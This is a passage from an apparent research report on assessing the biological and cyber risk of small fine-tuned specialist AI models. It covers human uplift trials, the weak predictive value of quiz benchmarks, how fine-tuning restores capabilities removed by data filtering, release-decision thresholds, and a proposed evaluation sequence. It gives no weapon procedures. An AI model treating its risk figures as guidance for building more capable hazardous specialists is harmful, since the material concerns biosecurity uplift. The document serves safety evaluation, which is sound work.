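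Bean and colleagues also checked whether an exam could have predicted this. They took 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from a standard medical test and found that each model's score was largely unrelated to the results of the people who used it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching problem right. They also tried replacing the participants with language models that played the part of patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones, so a developer cannot easily replace a human trial with simulated users.

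Medicine is a limited parallel to deliberate misuse because these participants had a hypothetical problem and little reason to persist, whereas someone trying to make a weapon might spend months learning to question a model well. The models are also old by current standards. But as in both biology studies, people got less out of the models than the models could produce alone, and their advantage over people without the models depended on how good the alternative was.

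### What carries over to a small specialist

All of these trials used general models, most of them the best available at the time. No public trial appears to have given people a small fine-tuned model or compared one with the model it came from. Reflection's planning trial comes closest in that it used open-weight models, but both were large general models, and participants did no laboratory work.

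The results for people working without a model carry over best to fine-tuned models. A beginner who downloads a specialist model still starts from the internet group's results of 55% at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 6.6% at the whole core sequence. The beginner still has to do the same practical work and explain to the model what has happened in a flask. Fine-tuning on biology texts doesn't help users describe a problem more fully. It could make matters worse if the model has become less able to follow instructions or ask for missing details, as happened to the nutrition model that stopped recognising questions outside its field.

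The size of the effect is harder to generalize to small specialist models. An eight-billion-parameter specialist would probably help a beginner less than the models in the laboratory trial did, because those models had far more general ability and could look at photographs. The best evidence is that OpenAI's much larger biology specialist was no better overall than o3, one of the models in the trial. A much smaller specialist made by a hobbyist is therefore also unlikely to surpass o3, which gave beginners little measurable help.

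The reanalysis provides the best counterargument. Many beginners failed at cloning because they got wrong advice at a step that depended on knowledge and analysis, and a specialist model that was right more often there could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology, makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. But the task required careful reasoning about particular sequences as well as factual knowledge, and most of the chemistry specialist models tested on reasoning about molecules did worse than their parent models.

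Three other differences could make a specialist model more useful in practice than the trials suggest. The first is that participants in the laboratory had models without safety classifiers, whereas leading closed models often refuse when a member of the public asks for hazardous help. A specialist model that answers may then help that person more than a stronger model that refuses.

The mid-2025 models averaged 41% on HPCT in Zhang and colleagues' study, while the open model Beam scored 61% in November 2026. Someone fine-tuning a model today can therefore start from one that has more knowledge than those the participants used, provided they have the hardware to run it. The upper limit of 2.62 on the benefit for a typical task applies to the mid-2025 models and should not be applied to specialist models built on later ones.

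The trials provide little evidence of how much models help trained people. A biologist can tell when a model's advice is wrong and knows what to ask next, so they might benefit considerably from a specialized model that would mislead a beginner. METR's essay calls for studies of expert teams but warns that such studies will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

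A trial comparing a specialist model with its parent would need to be large if it measured only the final outcome. If 5.2% of people completed the core sequence with the parent, as in the group with models, and the specialist doubled this to 10.4%, the standard formula gives about 410 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each group, cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

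Measuring an earlier step would cost much less. Among people with models who requested materials for the cloning task, 55% used the right parts. If a specialist model raised that to 75%, a trial with about 85 people in each group could detect the difference. Participants could choose the parts at a computer in an afternoon. The test would show whether the extra knowledge from fine-tuning reaches the person using the model, but not whether anyone could finish the work.

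## Judging a specialist's threat from test results

Anyone deciding whether to release a specialist model, or how much to worry about one that is already public, will usually have a few test scores and no trial of people using it. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, concluded that low scores on question tests are reassuring for the leading general models and high scores are hard to interpret. Low scores are less reassuring for specialist models.

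### Epoch AI's argument

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They argue that a model with poor results on question tests probably adds very little risk, but that good results are "highly ambiguous" because these tests leave out so much of the real work. They found VCT, with its practical laboratory problems, much more informative than WMDP, which often reminded them of a science quiz. They also doubted ProtocolQA, since its errors are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

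Anthropic had just put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, saying it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon. Ho and Berg saw no strong evidence that language models could do this, but they judged the precaution largely justified. These judgments are compatible because weak tests can rule out neither a serious threat nor a harmless model.

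Ho and Berg also found that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to check their reasoning. In one of Anthropic's planning trials, for example, the threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times the score of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale.

As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk. This is a particular problem for specialist models, because many of them are built from open models made by such companies. A group that fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models may have no developer's assessment of the original to build on.

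### How much developers rely on quizzes

By Ho and Berg's count, automatically marked question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations in June 2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since moved away from them. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a closed general model, lists seven chemical and biological evaluations, and only VCT is a question test. That is about 14%, although counting related tasks separately would change the figure. Of the other six, one is red teaming, one is a planning exercise for teams of biologists, and four are kinds of task in which the model has to design or predict something.

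OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several tests that were new in November 2026. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experimental results will support. In another, it tries to develop new methods in computational biology. A third measures how much of a several-week laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out in simulation. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on the simulated project. Such tests are much closer to real work than a quiz is, but their scores are harder to interpret until somebody has established what a high score means.

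Task-level tests can also be poor proxies. Anthropic plans to drop one of its DNA design tests because it increasingly doubts that the score reflects whether a design would work biologically. The automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would fail.

Developers of small specialist models have less money for such work and often report only question-and-answer tests. Cisco's security model, for instance, was released with scores for quizzes and labelling exercises but none for security challenges.

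### When a low score stops being reassuring

The kind of training matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 specialist models (5%) would give an attacker substantial practical help. A knowledge quiz flags 95 of them, but it also flags 1,140 of the 1,900 harmless models (60%), because a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology also scores well.

That leaves 765 models with low scores, of which 5 are dangerous, so a low score cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.7%. Of the 1,235 models with high scores, 95 are dangerous, so a high score raises the risk only to 7.7%. This matches Ho and Berg's conclusion that a low score is reassuring but a high score is weak evidence of danger.

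The reassurance depends on the quiz catching 95% of the dangerous models. That rate may be realistic for general models, in which knowledge and practical ability tend to rise together. But a developer can train a model on attempts at tasks, which may make it more useful without teaching it many of the facts in a quiz. Suppose all 100 dangerous models were trained like this and the quiz flags only half of them. Then 50 of the 810 low-scoring models would be dangerous, or about 6%.

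| Share of dangerous models that the quiz flags | Risk after a low score | Risk after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 4.2% |

If the quiz flags 60% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones, it provides no information about which are dangerous. If it flags only 50% of the dangerous models and still 60% of the harmless ones, it is misleading, because a model with a low score is then more likely to be dangerous than one with a high score. Nobody knows the true rates for specialists. *Cyber-Zero* trained security models on practice attempts, and they solved many more challenges afterwards. It did not give them a quiz, so their knowledge scores may have risen as well.

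The chance that a high-scoring specialist is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous specialists are. If only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous and the quiz flagged 95% of those, that chance would be only about 0.16%. The quiz would flag about 630 harmless models for every dangerous one.

### Models that cannot answer questions

Knowledge tests don't work on every specialist model. Biological sequence models learn from the letters that represent DNA or proteins instead of from ordinary text. They can estimate how plausible a sequence is or help predict what a mutation will do, but they cannot read a question about virology. Researchers use these models widely in biotechnology, and few of the models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but in only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models.

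A few developers have tried to make sequence models safer by leaving certain viruses out of the training data. Two studies tested whether this works, and each had to use something other than a knowledge quiz.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They applied it to Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model with seven billion parameters, whose developers had left out the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The tests use three measures:

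- perplexity, which is lower when the model is better at predicting real virus sequences;
- the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements of their effects;
- the correlation between predicted and measured virulence, or how deadly a virus is, based on animal data for one type of virus.

Fine-tuning sharply lowered (improved) the model's perplexity on virus sequences, but it raised the best correlation between the model's internal signals and virulence by only about 5%, from 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity may not be a suitable proxy for what the model encodes about virulence. The correlation for mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is close to the level of comparable models trained without filtering but still weak on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

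The second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations. It covers protein models trained from scratch, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size. In the largest model, the average correlation for mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, although a single family of viruses accounted for most of the drop.

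Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise concludes that filtering in open biological models slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

Neither study shows how dangerous these models are. Maiwald and colleagues say they measured capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects a change in such scores to biological risk. Wei and colleagues say their results do not directly show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat, because its predictions are still only modestly accurate. Each team also worked with only one model family, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once.

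A person would also have to turn a sequence model's predictions into laboratory work, so the model's practical value probably depends even more on the user's skill than a chatbot's does. A trial with beginners might therefore show no uplift from a model that would be very useful to an expert.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

A false alarm means restricting a harmless model. Suppose a veterinary college fine-tunes an open model on animal diseases, and the result scores 86% on WMDP biology. If the college withholds the model because of that score, vets and researchers lose a useful tool. The public is no safer if the model offers nothing beyond the general models that already score 86%. Withholding models can also hold back safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

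A developer that misses a threat releases a dangerous model. If the model is open-weight, the release cannot be undone, and the developer cannot see who is using the copies. Casper and colleagues cite open models that people have already fine-tuned and shared specifically for malicious tasks.

The two costs determine how certain a developer needs to be. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is better on average when

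p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the threshold for withholding a model is a 1/101 chance that it is dangerous, or about 1%. In the invented example, the developer would then withhold a high-scoring model (7.7% risk) and release a low-scoring one (0.7% risk). If dangerous models were mostly trained on tasks, it would have to withhold low-scoring models too, because their risk would be about 6%.

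If the dangerous release is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and the developer would release every model regardless of its score. The quiz changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the probability of danger after a low score and the probability after a high one. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about a release because they weigh the consequences differently.

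Withholding every flagged model in the example would block 95 dangerous models, but it would also block 1,140 harmless ones, or 12 for each dangerous one.

Developers of closed models can sell access to a potentially dangerous model while keeping safeguards in place. Anthropic does this with models it treats as potentially dangerous, by blocking hazardous requests, restricting who can get exemptions, and securing the weights against theft. An open-weight developer cannot enforce such measures once the weights are public. It can release in stages, as Casper and colleagues suggest, by first giving limited access and watching for unexpected uses, so that it can still change its mind before publishing the weights.

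### Absolute and relative thresholds

OpenAI compares its models with a fixed standard, its High level, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help novices. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product reached this level but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic handles its lower threshold much the same way. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, so it treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it could.

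Anthropic also has a higher threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new type of weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold, largely because expert testers found the model weak at new ideas and strategic judgement. Of the three experts who tested it on chemistry, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it rests on subjective ratings from a few people, with no sign of any independent check.

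A developer can also set an earlier warning level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* now includes "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. An ambiguous quiz score seems well suited to this kind of warning, because it can justify further testing but not a restriction.

Reflection and Meta compare their models with models that are already available. Reflection rates a model "Limited" if it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. It gave Beam this rating in all four of its risk categories. Meta compared its Code World Model (CWM) with three popular open models and released it after finding that it generally performed at or below their level.

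The outcome of such a comparison can depend on the tests. In Meta's cybersecurity results, the models had ten attempts at each of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges and ten attempts to break into each of ten practice machines, which required a series of steps.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Challenges solved (of 40) | Average share of steps completed on the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54% |
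| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 54% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 42% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest quiz score and solved the fewest challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest quiz score and solved the most. With only four models and gaps of a few challenges, this is weak evidence that models with higher quiz scores solve fewer challenges. The two practical tests also ranked the models differently. Llama completed the largest average share of steps on the machines, although no model broke into any of them completely. The results are still reassuring about CWM, which did not come first on any of the three tests. A specialist that led on one test and trailed on the others would be much harder to judge.

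Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it intends to explore such tests in future. The comparison therefore covers CWM as released, but not the specialist models others might make from it.

### Small steps that add up

In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI raised a serious objection to relative thresholds, which is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose 4 in 100 beginners succeed at a dangerous task with the best open model available. Each new model raises this by one percentage point, which its developer reasonably considers immaterial. After ten releases, 14 in 100 beginners succeed, though no developer has broken the rule. The problem could be worse for specialist models, because many more groups can afford to fine-tune a model than to build one, and each can use the previous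 group's model as its baseline.

However, withholding a new model achieves very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. A developer that applied only a fixed threshold might also withhold a model much weaker than those already in circulation.

Developers could compare a new model with the best models available today, to show what it adds, and with a fixed set of older models, to show how much the total has grown. In the example, the tenth developer would report one point on the first comparison and ten on the second. It still could not solve the problem alone, since withholding its model would remove only the last point. Somebody would have to set a limit on the total that applied to every developer.

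Common rules are developing mainly around large companies. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example document for developers, written from the point of view of a hypothetical frontier developer, that links to the European Union's code of practice. It includes standards for evaluation teams' qualifications and resources and for the rigour of their tests, and it gives independent external assessors a role after release. The veterinary college could not afford such a team, so a realistic procedure for specialists has to start with cheap tests and require expensive ones only when the results justify them.

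### A test sequence for a specialist

The evidence on fine-tuning suggests the order below. The costs are rough, and some come from projects much larger than a small developer would need.

| Stage | What the developer does | Known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Gives the same questions to the specialist, its base model and a current general model | Mostly computing time |
| Unseen questions | Repeats the comparison with new, private questions that require written answers | WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 3,668 questions |
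| Tasks | Tests all three models on protocols, designs or security challenges | Under five hours for more than 300 security challenges |
| People | Compares groups who use the specialist with groups who use the alternatives | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial |

In the first stage, the evaluator compares the specialist with its base model to measure what fine-tuning has changed, and with the current general model to measure what the specialist would add for somebody who can already download the general one. The evaluator should count refusals separately from wrong answers, give all the models the same practice with the question format, and check whether the specialist has lost any general ability. If the specialist beats its base model but not the general model, its extra knowledge is probably available elsewhere.

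The test needs new questions because the specialist may have trained on the published ones or on the papers behind them. WMDP's questions cost at least $55 each, so a private set of 200 would cost about $11,000 at the same rate. Small developers could share a set if an independent organisation kept the questions secret and ran the test for them.

Whether it makes sense to give task-level tests only to models with high quiz scores depends on how the models were trained. Suppose a task-level test flags 90% of the dangerous models in the group of 2,000 and 10% of the harmless ones, regardless of their quiz scores.

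| | Quiz catches 95% of dangerous models | Quiz catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed if only high scorers take the task test | About 14 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Dangerous models missed if every model takes it | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Testing every model would raise the number of harmless models flagged at the end from 114 to 190. That increase seems acceptable if the quiz misses half of the dangerous models, but not if it catches nearly all of them. A quiz can therefore screen models trained only on text, provided the screening threshold is low. Models trained on attempts at tasks should go straight to task-level tests regardless of their quiz scores, as should sequence models, which need their own tests. Security challenges require so few resources that any model specialized in security can be given them.

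The human baseline is likely to be the main expense in biology. Specialists in machine learning for biology earn the equivalent of an estimated $150 to $250 an hour, according to the outside review of Mythos 5.1. A task that takes them two to three hours would cost $300 to $750 per person, or $3,600 to $9,000 for a baseline of twelve people.

The same review shows how an evaluator can underestimate a model by giving it too few resources. In one of Anthropic's design tasks, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost $50 at the advertised price of Claude Fable 5.1, a related model. The review estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources. An evaluator should run the task with several budgets and report how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit.

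An open-weight developer should also carry out worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because others can continue training the model from where the developer stopped. This is expensive for a large model but much cheaper for an eight-billion-parameter one. A small developer that cannot do it safely could ask a specialist organisation to run the test and publish only the scores.

Few specialist models should need an uplift trial with people. Anthropic may omit these trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The same reasoning applies to a specialist model that does no better on tasks than a general model people can already download. The right comparison is with the strongest available model that answers hazardous requests, even if it is much less capable than a general model that refuses them.

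If the specialist does clearly better on tasks, the developer can first run a trial on a small part of the work, such as choosing materials at a computer. This trial needs about 85 people in each group. A full laboratory trial makes sense only if the first trial shows a benefit and the possible harm is severe.

Ho and Berg point out that even a laboratory trial can misjudge the threat. It may overestimate the threat if the substitute task is too easy or if the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and it may underestimate it because real attackers could have more time and determination than volunteers.

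A trial's result also depends on who takes part. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A trial that recruited only beginners could therefore find no uplift while leaving out the people a specialist model helps most.
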